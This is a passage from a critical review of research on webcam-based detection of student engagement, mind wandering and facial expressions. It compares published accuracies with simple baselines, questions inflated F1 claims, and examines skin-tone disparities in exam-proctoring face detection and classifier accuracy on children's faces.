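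These classifiers can still be useful despite their low accuracy. Bosch and colleagues balanced the training data so that the classifiers would flag rare states, which lowers accuracy, and ROC-AUC shows that the scores carry information. The researchers recommend using the classifiers only to trigger responses that do no harm when the classifier is wrong. For example, a game could offer an easier level after a frustrating one instead of telling the student that they seem frustrated.

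The ROC-AUC figures are also uncertain. The test data contained only about 29 cases of delight and 35 of confusion, so the figure for confusion has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. For each state, the researchers tried 14 kinds of classifier and several window lengths and reported the best result, so the true values are probably somewhat lower.

### Why visible behaviour is easier to detect

Students who were off task moved more and turned their heads more. Delighted students moved about and smiled. The other states had much weaker signs, as the effect sizes that Bosch and colleagues report for each feature make clear. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, ranking moments by that feature alone gives

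ROC-AUC = Φ(|d|/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The best feature for off-task behaviour was the amount of body movement (d = 1.24, equivalent to a ROC-AUC of 0.81). For boredom and confusion it was variation in side-to-side head angle (d = 0.40, AUC = 0.61), and for frustration it was variation in how far the upper lip was raised (d = 0.42, AUC = 0.62). These AUCs are close to those of the full classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers' other features added little. Engaged students mostly had neutral faces, and no feature had a d above 0.16 for engagement.

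The labels are another reason. Students were labelled off task when they did something visible, such as using a phone or watching another student's screen. To judge whether a student was bored or confused, the observers could also listen to what the student said and see whether they were stuck in the game. The video classifiers received neither kind of information. It's unclear how much this mattered, because classifiers that used only the game's records did worse than the video ones, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.569 against 0.668.

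All of these figures describe agreement with the observers, not with what the students felt.

Outward signs have a similar advantage in ordinary lessons. *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom* covers 15 students at a German secondary school, seven in grade 8 and eight in grade 12. Cameras at the front of the room filmed them from 2 to 10 metres away, which made the software's task harder than it would be with a laptop webcam. Two raters scored visible engagement every second, and the researchers grouped the scores into low, medium and high.

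The team compared two sets of features. The attention features came from a network trained to estimate head pose, and the affect features from one trained to recognise expressions. The team trained each classifier on all but one of the students in a grade, then tested it on the remaining student. The best ROC-AUC with attention features was 0.620 in grade 8 and about 0.720 in grade 12. With affect features, it was 0.610 in grade 8 and 0.622 in grade 12. Combining the two sets helped slightly in grade 8 (0.633) but not in grade 12.

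The advantage of attention features is therefore clear only among the eight older students. Differences between the networks may also partly explain it, since the expression network was only 58% accurate on its own validation images, and head pose is easier to estimate from a distance than a subtle expression. Even so, it makes sense that head pose works better when raters define engagement by visible behaviour.

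### Newer results beside simple baselines

The results since then look much better at first sight. *PriorNet*, from May 2026, reports 69.06% accuracy on DAiSEE and 73.58% on EngageNet, both with four engagement levels and both on people who were not in the training data. These are the results of the main person-independent tests beside the simplest available baseline:

| Test | Levels | Accuracy | Baseline |
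|---|---|---|---|
| German grade 12 lessons | 3 | 52% or 59% | 52% |
| DAiSEE | 4 | 69% | at least 47% |
| EngageNet | 4 | 74% | about 49% |
| Older rehabilitation patients | 2 | 67% | 58% |
| EduGage (mostly wearable sensors) | 2 | 71% | 63% |

Except for EduGage, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The German study has two possible accuracies because its published figures for the medium level add up to 113%. Overall accuracy is 59% if the share of correct answers for that level is right, or 52% if the two shares of wrong answers are right. The lower figure is no better than always answering "medium".

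In DAiSEE, 94% of all clips are in the top two engagement levels. If the test set has a similar mix, always guessing the more common of the two would be at least 47% accurate. PriorNet's 69% is clearly better than that, but it depends almost entirely on telling "high" from "very high" engagement. A classifier could miss every disengaged student and still score up to 94%, so 69% is little evidence of whether PriorNet can find the students a teacher would worry about.

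When researchers report results for each engagement level, classifiers do worst on low engagement. In the German grade 12 lessons, the classifier labelled only 10% of low-engagement seconds correctly and labelled 46% as "high".

Progress on these benchmarks has been steady but slow. The DAiSEE paper reported 57.9% in 2016, and results have risen by about 11 points in the decade since, though not all the studies used the same protocol. On EngageNet, PriorNet is 2.3 points ahead of the best earlier result. That lead is within the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points either way for 1,071 clips if we treat them as independent. The clips come from only 11 people, so the real margin is wider. They are also the validation clips, which researchers can use to choose between versions of a model.

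Most systems drop frames in which the detector finds no face, but PriorNet replaces them with blank ones so the model can learn what a missing face tends to mean. This change alone raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.2% on EngageNet and from 64.5% to 66.2% on DAiSEE, more than either of PriorNet's other two changes did. The result fits the earlier finding that a missing face can be a useful signal.

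Most engagement datasets contain recordings of young, healthy students. *OPEN* (Abedi, Safa and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 11 cardiac patients, with an average age of 66.5, who attended weekly online classes from home. Observers marked patients at each moment as engaged or, if they were off task or looked bored, as not engaged. The best classifier correctly labelled 67% of ten-second clips from people it had not seen, compared with the 58% that would be correct if every clip were labelled "engaged". Its F1 score was 0.69, but labelling every clip "engaged" would score 0.73.

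Base rates explain why emotional states seem easier to detect than on-task behaviour in this dataset, contrary to the pattern in the physics game. A classifier named the patient's emotional state correctly in 91.7% of clips from new people, but observers had labelled 94% of the clips "calm/satisfied", so always giving that answer would have been more accurate. It correctly judged whether patients were on task in only 60.5% of clips, which is slightly above the baseline of 58%.

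Short lapses may be especially hard to detect. Abedi and colleagues also cut the videos wherever a patient's state changed, so that each spell in one state counted once, whatever its length. Half of these spells lasted nine seconds or less. With the same features, one type of network had a ROC-AUC of 0.663 on ten-second clips but 0.504 on the spells, which is no better than guessing. This may be because long spells are easier to recognise and supply many of the ten-second clips. However, the network also had fewer than half as many spells as clips to learn from.

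EduGage comes closer to the student's own experience, because its labels are the students' ratings of how hard it was to pay attention. Leng and colleagues trained a model on 11 streams of sensor data, and it separated easy from difficult minutes with 71% accuracy on held-out students. A baseline without sensors, which predicted a student's rating from those that other students gave at about the same point in the video, reached 63%. The model's macro-F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the baseline. Giving the same answer every time in a two-way task can score at most 0.50, so the sensors seem to carry some information.

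The webcam may have supplied little of that information. It provided only an eye-tracking stream, and the other streams came from devices such as a headband, a ring and a chest strap. None of the best combinations of six or fewer streams included eye tracking, and the chest strap's heart recording alone scored 74%. The researchers picked the best combinations from 2,047 tested on 16 students, so the ranking is unreliable, but it gives no reason to think that most of the information came from the webcam.

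Repeating a student's last rating also predicted the next one, about a minute later, more accurately than the EduGage model did (79% versus 76%). The model had no access to earlier ratings, so combining it with them might work better than either alone. But if a product can collect ratings from students once a minute, it may not need the sensors.

### What personal data add

Students differ in how they look when they are engaged, which is a reason to adapt the classifier to each person. The researchers in the German study tried this with 60 seconds of labelled video per student. They started with a classifier trained on other students and picked the ten one-second clips where it was least sure which of its two most likely answers was right. An expert labelled these clips, and the researchers added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. They ran this cycle six times. Labelling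 all 60 clips takes an expert only a few minutes.

This raised ROC-AUC by 0.084 on average, which is a lot when the starting values are between 0.6 and 0.72. The gain was larger for affect features (0.098) than for attention features (0.069), perhaps because people differ more in their expressions than in how they turn their heads. Gains for individual students ranged from 0.03 to 0.29.

Personal data helped less with recognising low engagement. In grade 12, the adapted classifier with attention features labelled 65% of all seconds correctly, compared with 52% for always answering "medium". But it recognised only 18.5% of the seconds with low engagement, up from 9.9%.

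The gain may also be smaller in practice. The 60 seconds came from the same pool of recordings as the rest of the student's data, so the classifier could learn how the student looked from a particular seat on a particular day. A fairer test would adapt the classifier with labels from one lesson and measure its accuracy in later lessons.

Abedi and colleagues' best result was 81% when clips from the same patients were in both the training and test sets, but the same method scored 64% on new patients. ROC-AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The paper's summary reports the 81%, but a rehabilitation clinic using the classifier on new patients should expect a score closer to 64%.

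More detailed data widened the gap in accuracy between patients the models had seen and new ones. Adding action units to gaze, head pose and estimated emotion raised one model's accuracy from 73% to 77% when the same patients were in the training and test sets, but lowered it from 67% to 61% on new patients. Doubling the number of frames per second had a similar but smaller effect. The extra detail probably helped the models learn individual patients' habits, which didn't help them classify new patients.

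It is unclear how much of the 17-point gap a real product could close with personal data, because clips from the same patient and session share a background, a camera position and a mood. Clips labelled in the first week of using a product would share none of these with clips from the sixth. The patients attended up to six weekly sessions, so it should be possible to check this by training a classifier on each patient's earlier sessions and testing it on later ones.

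### Another day, another lesson, another dataset

The physics-game classifiers performed about as well when training and test data came from different days as when they came from the same day. Bosch and colleagues left delight out of this comparison. For the other four emotional states, the average ROC-AUC was 0.640 with same-day data and 0.627 with different-day data. For off-task behaviour, the ROC-AUC was 0.774 with same-day data and 0.781 with different-day data. In both cases, the test students were not in the training data.

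Testing on different class periods, with different light and at a different time of day, lowered the average score over all five states from 0.687 to 0.668. The score for confusion fell most, from 0.649 to 0.590. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale of 0 to 1, so the confusion classifier lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing, while the average advantage fell by about 10%.

These results are encouraging for a school that wants to train a classifier one week and use it the next. They don't show how well a classifier would work in other settings, because the school, game, webcams and observers were the same throughout.

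To find out how well engagement classifiers work beyond a single dataset, researchers would have to train on one engagement dataset and test on another, as they have done for expressions. *PriorNet* includes a "cross-dataset summary" of four datasets, but it trains and tests a separate version of the model on each, so the summary doesn't show how a model trained on one dataset performs on another. Abedi and colleagues leave tests on other datasets to future work.

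Differences in labelling would make such a test hard to interpret, as they do for expressions. In DAiSEE, engagement is labelled as an emotional state, whereas in OPEN a patient who looks calm but is off task counts as not engaged. The proportion of clips labelled engaged also differs. When the labels are reduced to two levels, it is about 94% in DAiSEE, 70% in EngageNet and 58% in OPEN. A classifier that labelled every clip "engaged" would therefore be about 36 points less accurate on OPEN than on DAiSEE.

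Engagement datasets are smaller than the expression collections that Jamróz and colleagues compared, and their definitions vary at least as much, so a loss similar to the 17 points they found would not be surprising. But this is a guess, and a high score on DAiSEE or EngageNet does not replace measuring the loss directly.

### Predicting eye movements instead of ratings

Researchers can avoid disagreements over labels by predicting something that software can measure. When attentive people watch the same video, their eyes tend to move similarly. Silvan Ortubay, Parra and Madsen (2024), in *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face*, used this similarity as the target. For every ten-second window, they correlated a viewer's iris movements with those of each other viewer and averaged the results, counting negative correlations as zero.

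An ordinary webcam is good enough to measure this similarity. Across 26 people, similarity calculated from webcam video correlated at 0.89 with similarity from a research eye tracker, and the webcam method needed no calibration. An error that shifts all of a person's gaze estimates to one side makes it hard to locate their gaze on the screen, but it doesn't affect a correlation.

The drawback is that the calculation needs recordings of other people watching the same video. Silvan Ortubay and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the similarity from one viewer's face alone, using ten seconds of facial and head movements. The training data came from 20 people who watched five short educational videos. R² here is the share of the variation over time in a viewer's similarity that the model explains, averaged over viewers:

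| Test | R² | Average error | Error when always predicting the training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 people, parts of their viewing held out | 0.384 | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| 29 new people, same videos | 0.259 | 0.126 | 0.149 |
| 28 new people, six new videos | 0.301 | 0.124 | 0.153 |

The model beat the constant prediction by 15% to 30% in every test. It was less accurate on new people, but using new videos as well did not reduce its accuracy further. None of the engagement classifiers above has shown as good a result on new material. However, all the recordings came from the same research project, so the cameras and room were probably similar.

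An R² of 0.26 to 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between predicted and actual similarity. That could be useful for averages over a class or a long video, but it leaves most of the variation in a single student's ten-second scores unexplained.

It is also unclear how much the predictions reflect attention. Similarity depends on the video as well as the viewer. Nearly everyone's eyes follow a moving animation but wander more during a long shot of a lecturer. The network relied mainly on eye movements, so it could have learned which movements usually occur when a video guides everyone's gaze. Its predictions would then hold for new people and new videos without distinguishing attentive from inattentive viewers at the same moment.

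The experiment that supplied the recordings included attentive and deliberately distracted viewers of the same video, and similarity in its eye-tracking data was substantially higher when people were attentive. The tests of the webcam model measure only how closely it predicts similarity, so they can't show whether its predictions would fall in the same way when a viewer is distracted. Comparing its predictions for the two conditions would show this.

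## Can a webcam detect mind wandering outside the laboratory?

So far, webcam detectors identify mind wandering outside the laboratory only slightly better than guessing, and they don't do much better in the laboratory. Detectors trained on students reading in a laboratory reached a best ROC-AUC of 0.66 on students watching a lecture at home and 0.61 on new readers in the laboratory. Many papers make detection look more accurate than this, mostly because they report F1 and compare it with a lenient baseline.

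### Films, texts and lectures

The first studies took place in laboratories. Bühler and colleagues date the first webcam detector to 2017, when researchers used facial movements, head pose and body movement to classify 45-second segments of recordings of people watching a film. Stewart, Bosch and D’Mello, in *Generalizability of Face-Based Mind Wandering Detection Across Task Contexts*, used recordings of 109 students watching a film and 152 reading a scientific text. They trained a detector on one task and tested it on the other. Zhao, Lofi and Hauff, in *Scalable Mind-Wandering Detection for MOOCs*, used webcam gaze data to detect mind wandering in 13 people watching two short lecture videos. Later studies used data from a school classroom, where students used a biology tutoring program, and Lee and colleagues’ recordings of people watching lectures at home in Korea.

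Most of these papers report how far F1 is above chance, where chance usually means flagging clips at random at the base rate. As the first section explained, flagging every clip gives a higher F1 than that. The table compares the two:

| Recordings | Setting | Best F1 | Published improvement over chance | F1 from flagging every clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Laboratory | 0.39 | 13% | 0.46 |
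| Reading, trained on film | Laboratory | 0.41 | 21% | 0.40 |
| Film, trained on reading | Laboratory | 0.44 | 22% | 0.44 |
| Lecture videos (gaze) | Laboratory | 0.41 | 16% | 0.45 |
| Reading | Laboratory | 0.48 | 25% | 0.46 |
| Tutoring program | Classroom | 0.41 | 20% | 0.42 |
| Lecture | Home | 0.36 | 15% | 0.29 |

The last column is approximate because several base rates are inferred from the published improvements. Even so, detection beats the stricter baseline by more than 0.02 only in the home lectures. In the laboratory reading study, the improvement shrinks from 25% to 3%.

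An F1 below the stricter baseline doesn't prove that a detector is useless, but other figures can be just as discouraging. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 31% of the webcam detector's flags were correct, only slightly more than the 29% of prompts at which people reported mind wandering. F1 ranged from 0 for some participants to 0.82 for one. The webcam detector had a slightly higher F1 than one using a professional eye tracker (0.41 against 0.36), which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that webcams are good enough for large-scale use. But two detectors that are both close to chance will also get similar scores, and 13 people are too few to tell the two detectors apart.

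### A classroom with better eye trackers

In *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues recorded 135 high-school students as they used the tutoring program. They used cameras and dedicated eye trackers that sell for hundreds of dollars. To protect the students' privacy, the software extracted facial movements live and stored no video. It got too few usable frames in 502 of 2,888 ten-second clips (17%).

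For moments with both face and eye-tracking data, the two face-based detectors had F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.31, below the 0.36 that labelling every moment as mind wandering would have scored. The two eye-tracker detectors scored 0.45 and 0.49. The eye tracker helped in this classroom, unlike in the small lecture study.

The paper also reports that eye-tracker detectors transferred from the laboratory to the classroom but not the other way round. A classroom-trained detector had an F1 of 0.59 on new students in the classroom and 0.33 in the laboratory. However, the 0.59 is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Students reported mind wandering at 23% of the probes. The detector flagged 52% of all probes, including 65% of those where students reported mind wandering. At most about 29% of its flags can therefore have been correct, but the paper reports 55%. Using 29% gives an F1 of about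 0.40.

Comparing hit rates with false-alarm rates avoids this problem:

| Trained in | Tested in | Mind wandering flagged | Other moments flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Classroom | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Laboratory | Classroom | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| Classroom | Laboratory | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

By this measure the detectors transferred in both directions, but there wasn't much accuracy to transfer.

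Hutt and colleagues then ran the classroom detector live with 39 new students. It flagged 55% of mind-wandering moments and 48% of other moments, with an F1 of 0.40. They say missing data partly explains why F1 fell from 0.59. If the earlier F1 should have been about 0.40, it hardly fell, though the gap between the hit and false-alarm rates did narrow.

### Webcam gaze at home

Hutt, Wong and colleagues, in *Webcam-Based Eye Tracking to Detect Mind Wandering and Comprehension Errors*, used WebGazer, a free browser library, instead of dedicated eye trackers. They ran the same online study with 105 university students and with 173 people from a paid research panel, who took part wherever they liked.

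Participants read or heard 60 three-sentence stories and chose the right ending for each from three options on the screen. During half the stories, a prompt had them report whether they were thinking about the story or something else. The detector used simple features, such as the number of gaze points, their spread, and how many fell on each part of the screen.

For both groups together, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A detector that used only reading time got 0.04, so the gaze data added something. These are the kappas for each combination of training and test group, always on people the detector had not seen:

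| | Tested on students | Tested on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on students | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Trained on the panel | 0.09 | 0.12 |

When the detector was trained on the panel instead of on other students, its kappa for students halved. On the panel, the detector trained on students did slightly better than the one trained on the panel itself. Hutt and colleagues describe a slight loss in both directions, but all four kappa values are low and the paper gives no margins of error, so the pattern could be due to chance. Both studies used the same task and software, so the comparison tests whether the detectors generalise to different people, not to a different activity.

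Unlike most of the others, which flagged too many moments, this detector flagged too few. It flagged about 10% of moments and caught 21% of the mind wandering, but 36% of its flags were right, twice the base rate of 18%. Its F1 was 0.25, lower than the 0.31 it would have scored by flagging every moment, even though doing so would provide no information.

Poor gaze tracking can't be the only obstacle, because a similar model predicted from the same recordings whether people would choose the right ending, with a kappa of 0.57. That was probably easier than detecting mind wandering, because people tend to look at the on-screen ending they are about to choose, and no part of the screen is linked to mind wandering in the same way.

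Glasses and dim lighting made little difference to the detector's accuracy. Kappa was 0.15 both for the 66 people who wore glasses and for the 212 who didn't. It was 0.13 in well-lit rooms and 0.17 in dim ones. With the lights off it was −0.20, but only eight people took part in the dark. These results are weak evidence that the detector can handle varied conditions, because a detector with a kappa of 0.15 has little accuracy to lose. The lighting categories also relied on participants' own descriptions.

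### From American readers to Korean lecture viewers

Bühler and colleagues changed much more between training and testing: the country, the task, the setting and the way of reporting mind wandering. They trained on 135 American students reading in a laboratory and tested on 15 Korean students watching a lecture at home.

The researchers compared explicit measurements from an older version of OpenFace, such as action units, head pose and gaze, with the 2,048 unnamed values per frame from the expression network. They fed each kind of input into several classifiers and also retrained part of the expression network. For the laboratory results, they trained on three-quarters of the readers and tested on the rest, in rotation. For the home results, they trained on all the laboratory readers.

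These are the best results in each setting, though not always from the same model:

| | New readers in the laboratory | Lecture viewers at home |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 17% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.612 | 0.658 |
| F1 at the default threshold | 0.459 | 0.352 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.480 | 0.356 |
| F1 from flagging every clip | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| AUC-PR | 0.398 | 0.265 |
| AUC-PR from guessing | 0.30 | 0.17 |

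The detectors' F1 scores were about a quarter lower at home than in the laboratory. The base rate of mind wandering was also lower at home, which would have reduced F1 even if the detectors ranked clips equally well. The F1 score for flagging every clip fell by more than a third. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, didn't fall.

The best laboratory F1, 0.48, barely exceeds 0.46. Bühler and colleagues reached it by trying nine thresholds and keeping the best, and they describe no separate data for choosing the threshold. The same procedure gave an F1 of 0.461 to a network using the OpenFace measurements, although its ROC-AUC of 0.507 was close to chance. With its threshold lowered to 0.1, that network in effect flagged everything, catching 99% of the mind-wandering clips, but only 30% of its flags were right.

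The ROC-AUC of 0.61 is better evidence that the detectors work at all. If we treat the roughly 3,400 clips as independent, the margin of error is about 0.02, so the signal is real but weak.

The paper's headline figures are 14% above chance in the laboratory and 11.4% at home. Bühler and colleagues calculate them from AUC-PR, for which guessing scores the base rate, so the laboratory figure is (0.398 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 14%. The calculation is legitimate, but the percentage depends heavily on the measure. The same laboratory network is 20% above chance by ROC-AUC. By F1, it is 20% above chance if chance means flagging clips at random at the base rate, but 4% below if chance means flagging every clip. Percentages above chance therefore can't be compared between papers unless the papers use the same measure and baseline.

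ROC-AUC was no lower at home, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.66 may be noise. The home figure has a margin of error of at least 0.04, and the true margin is larger because all the clips come from 15 people. Lee and colleagues had also excluded more than half of the original participants, including those with poor video and those whose answers seemed unreliable, which probably made the remaining clips easier to classify. Finally, the home viewers answered a probe every 40 seconds, so their recorded lapses include ones they wouldn't have noticed themselves, which may be more visible.

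The choice of input mattered more than the change of setting. With OpenFace measurements, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.54 in the laboratory and from 0.47 to 0.60 at home. With the expression network's values, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.61 in the laboratory and from 0.57 to 0.66 at home. An analysis of the expression network found that the eyes and mouth were the parts of the image that influenced it most.

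### Women, men and averages per person

The detectors worked better for women than for men. In the laboratory, the model that performed best for women was 19.5% above chance for women and 8.7% above chance for men, measured by AUC-PR. At home, the model that performed best for women was 20.9% above chance for women and 3.1% above chance for men.

Bühler and colleagues suggest that the gap between women and men arose because the training data contained more women (59%) and the women reported more mind wandering. That may explain part of the laboratory gap, which appeared mainly in the larger networks that process frames in sequence and need more training data. The home gap is harder to interpret because, in a sample of only eight women and seven men, one or two unusual people could have produced it.

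Accuracy looks much better when the predictions are averaged for each person. In the laboratory, the share of a student's clips that the detector flagged as mind wandering correlated at 0.58 with the share the student reported. At home the correlation was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.80. The home correlation rose to 0.80 when Bühler and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, but they seem to have chosen that threshold using the same 15 people. The webcam-gaze detector of Hutt and colleagues had a lower correlation, 0.27 across 278 people.

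Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. In the laboratory, one of the networks flagged 37% of mind-wandering clips and 25% of the others. At those rates, a student whose mind wandered in half of all clips would have about 31% of their clips flagged, and one whose mind wandered in a tenth would have about 26% flagged. With only 25 clips per student, chance typically moves that share by about 9 percentage points, so the correlation should be nearer 0.3 than 0.58.

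The detector may therefore also pick up lasting differences between students, such as a tired or restless appearance in people who wander a lot. It would then be better at identifying which students tend to drift off than at detecting when they do. These differences could also raise ROC-AUC, because it compares clips from different people as well as clips from the same person. To find out, researchers would have to calculate ROC-AUC separately for each person.

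### Six webcam datasets under one procedure

Bodonhelyi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of mind-wandering detection in education and then tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, always on people who were not in the training data. Three of the datasets consist of face video, and three contain gaze recorded at home, at least two of them with WebGazer. These are the models with the highest F1 on each:

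| Dataset | Setting | Base rate in the test data | F1 | F1 from flagging every clip | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (face, reading) | Laboratory | 39% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Korea (face, lecture) | Home | 25% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Germany (face, lecture) | Laboratory | 42% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| New Hampshire (gaze, stories) | Home | 30% | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| USA (gaze, reading) | Home | 37% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
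| Online (gaze, video) | Home | 42% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The base rates are calculated from the published improvements over chance. None of the models beats the stricter baseline by more than 0.05, and two fall below it.

The first section used the model for the USA dataset to show how badly F1 and ROC-AUC can disagree. The paper reports the model's F1 of 52.8% as 25.2% above chance, although its ROC-AUC was only 50.6%, where chance is 50%. The published percentages fit a test set of 84 clips, in which the model caught 28 of the 31 mind-wandering clips by flagging 75 clips in total.

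A higher F1 also doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Bodonhelyi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.59 on the Colorado data, the laboratory readings that Bühler and colleagues used, and present it as an improvement on the 0.42 that a neural network scored in the original study. But their version of the data has a higher base rate, which raises F1 for any model that flags most clips. Their ROC-AUC was 0.60, about the same as the 0.61 that Bühler and colleagues got.

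The figures in the German video row are inconsistent. The model flagged 74% of the mind-wandering clips, and its accuracy implies that it also flagged 50% of the others. A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and never falls as the threshold loosens. It must therefore stay at 0.74 or higher over the right half of the plot, so the area under it (AUC) is at least 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. This makes the published AUC of 0.33 impossible. If the software reversed the order of the scores, the true AUC would be about 0.67, but the paper doesn't report whether this happened. The team that recorded the data got an AUC-PR of 0.526 from the faces at a base rate of 40%, so the faces do seem to contain some information about mind wandering.

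The neural networks that Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained on video mostly failed to learn anything usable, which weakens their conclusion that traditional models beat neural networks on video. On the Colorado and Korean data, the networks' recall averaged 60% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points. This fits three runs that flagged every clip as mind wandering and two that flagged none. The Korean test set is also tiny. The percentages fit 171 clips, which would come from about two people.

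A further experiment took the mind-wandering clips from after the probe instead of before it, on the theory that people who have drifted off visibly re-engage with the material. ROC-AUC on the Korean data rose from 0.56 to 0.67. But the on-task clips still came from before the probes, so the models may have learned to recognise someone who has just answered a question.

The benchmark trains and tests within each dataset, so it doesn't measure transfer from one setting to another. The study by Bühler and colleagues is still the main evidence on transfer for webcam detectors in realistic settings, and it is based on 15 people.

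### What a weak detector could still do

Researchers who build webcam-based mind-wandering detectors mostly accept that the detectors are inaccurate. They argue that the detectors are still accurate enough to find the passages of a course where many people's minds wander, or to trigger prompts that do no harm if the detector is wrong.

Finding such passages relies on averaging over many viewers. The home detector with an F1 of 0.352 flagged 83% of mind-wandering clips and about 58% of the others. If 20% of viewers were mind wandering during one passage of a lecture and 40% during another, it would flag 63% of viewers in the first and 68% in the second. A researcher would need about 1,500 viewers per passage to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking viewers whether their minds had wandered would require only about 80 per passage.

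A large online course may well have 1,500 viewers, and a webcam doesn't interrupt them. But averaging across viewers removes only random errors. If a dense slide makes everyone squint or sit still, the detector could flag attentive viewers of that slide more often, and adding viewers wouldn't correct this. The per-person correlations don't address this problem, because they compare people, not passages. To test a detector for comparing passages, researchers would have to check whether it ranks them in the same order as self-reports do.

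Hutt and colleagues recommend "fail-soft" prompts, such as asking students to explain what they have just read. This may bring back a student whose mind has wandered, and for an attentive student it is just revision. Bühler and colleagues prefer to wait and later suggest passages to reread or watch again. They cite studies in which prompts based on dedicated eye trackers reduced mind wandering or its effect on comprehension, but note that the studies measured only short-term effects.

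A detector that flags less often suits this use better. One of the home networks caught 28% of the mind wandering, and 32% of its flags were right. Two in three prompts would still go to someone who was paying attention, but only 17% of prompts at random moments would reach someone whose mind was wandering. To find out whether that difference matters for learning, researchers would still have to compare webcam-triggered prompts with the same number of prompts at random moments, because being asked to explain a text may help students whether or not their minds had wandered.

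## For which people are the classifiers less accurate?

Expression classifiers are less accurate for older adults, people with facial paralysis and children whose mouths are open. One exam-proctoring program also lost the faces of dark-skinned students more often than those of other students. Some comparisons found no gap, including one between Black and White children. Many of these studies compare groups that also differ in cameras, tasks or labels, and those differences may explain the gaps.

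A classifier can fail a group of people in three ways:

- The software misses their faces, so it returns no score or treats them as absent.
- The software finds the face, but the classifier draws the boundary between two answers in the wrong place for that group. For example, it may treat an older person's wrinkles as a frown.
- The labels are biased. If annotators tend to see anger in one group's calm faces, a classifier trained on their labels will do the same, and a test that uses the same labels won't show the problem.

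### Missed faces in online exams

Proctoring software films students during online exams and flags possible cheating, such as a face missing from the picture. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined the output of one such program, Respondus Monitor, for 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone. These are the averages per student:

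| | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about 80% of the difference in flags between the darker and lighter groups, so the main cause seems to be that the program failed to detect faces. The program also rates each student's priority for instructor review, and students with darker skin were more likely to be rated medium or high. When the researchers compared students by self-reported race instead of skin tone, the only significant differences were between Black and White students.

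Differences in behaviour probably don't explain this. The researchers watched the videos of 298 students and saw possible cheating in 12, none of whom were Black. Students of different skin tones were about equally likely to leave the picture or cover part of their face at least once, but the researchers didn't count how often each student did so. The scores were also a poor guide to cheating, since 8 of the 12 suspected students had a low priority for review.

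Lighting may be part of the explanation. Students with darker or medium skin more often had the light behind them or to one side, though the difference was small. Poor light could also exaggerate the link between skin tone and missed faces, because it makes a student look darker and harder to detect, and the researchers judged skin tone from a photograph taken at the start of the exam. Lighting can't be the whole explanation, because self-reported race doesn't depend on the photograph, and the videos showed no significant difference in lighting between racial groups.

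Better lighting doesn't always help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student whom another program, Examplify, rejected for "poor lighting". He still couldn't sign in from the brightest room in his apartment.

The only measured difference between men and women was that the program detected men's faces slightly less often. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with the darkest skin fare much worse than men with similar skin, but the detection rates (78% and 81%) are close, and the groups had only 24 women and 17 men. The data also come from one product at one university in autumn 2020, and the company may have changed its face detector since.

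In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) later studied how human proctors use such signals. They found that proctors were less likely to report rule violations by test takers of similar nationality to their own. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this favouritism than purely human ones, though the researchers want more evidence. They didn't test whether face detection has become more equal across skin tones.

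### Five classifiers on children's faces

Hallmen and colleagues audited five freely available expression classifiers on photographs and videos of children. All five were trained on AffectNet, which consists mostly of adult faces. Of the four photograph sets, the easiest had 80 studio portraits with textbook expressions, and the largest, CAFE, had 1,192 photographs of children aged 2 to 8.

These are the accuracies over seven expressions on AffectNet's validation images and on the two child sets. In the last column, the researchers had retrained the classifier's final layer on other CAFE children:

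| Classifier | AffectNet | Studio portraits of children | CAFE | CAFE, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiEffLib | 68% | 95% | 64% | 91% |
| EmoNet | 59% | 96% | 63% | 88% |
| DDAMFN++ | 65% | 96% | 64% | 84% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 54% | 89% | 49% | 86% |
| LibreFace | 50% | 66% | 58% | 75% |

Every classifier did worse on CAFE than on the studio portraits. According to *Hugging Rain Man* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the children in CAFE imitated expressions in a laboratory. The drop is therefore from textbook poses to the more varied poses of young children, although Hallmen and colleagues describe it as a drop from posed to naturalistic faces.

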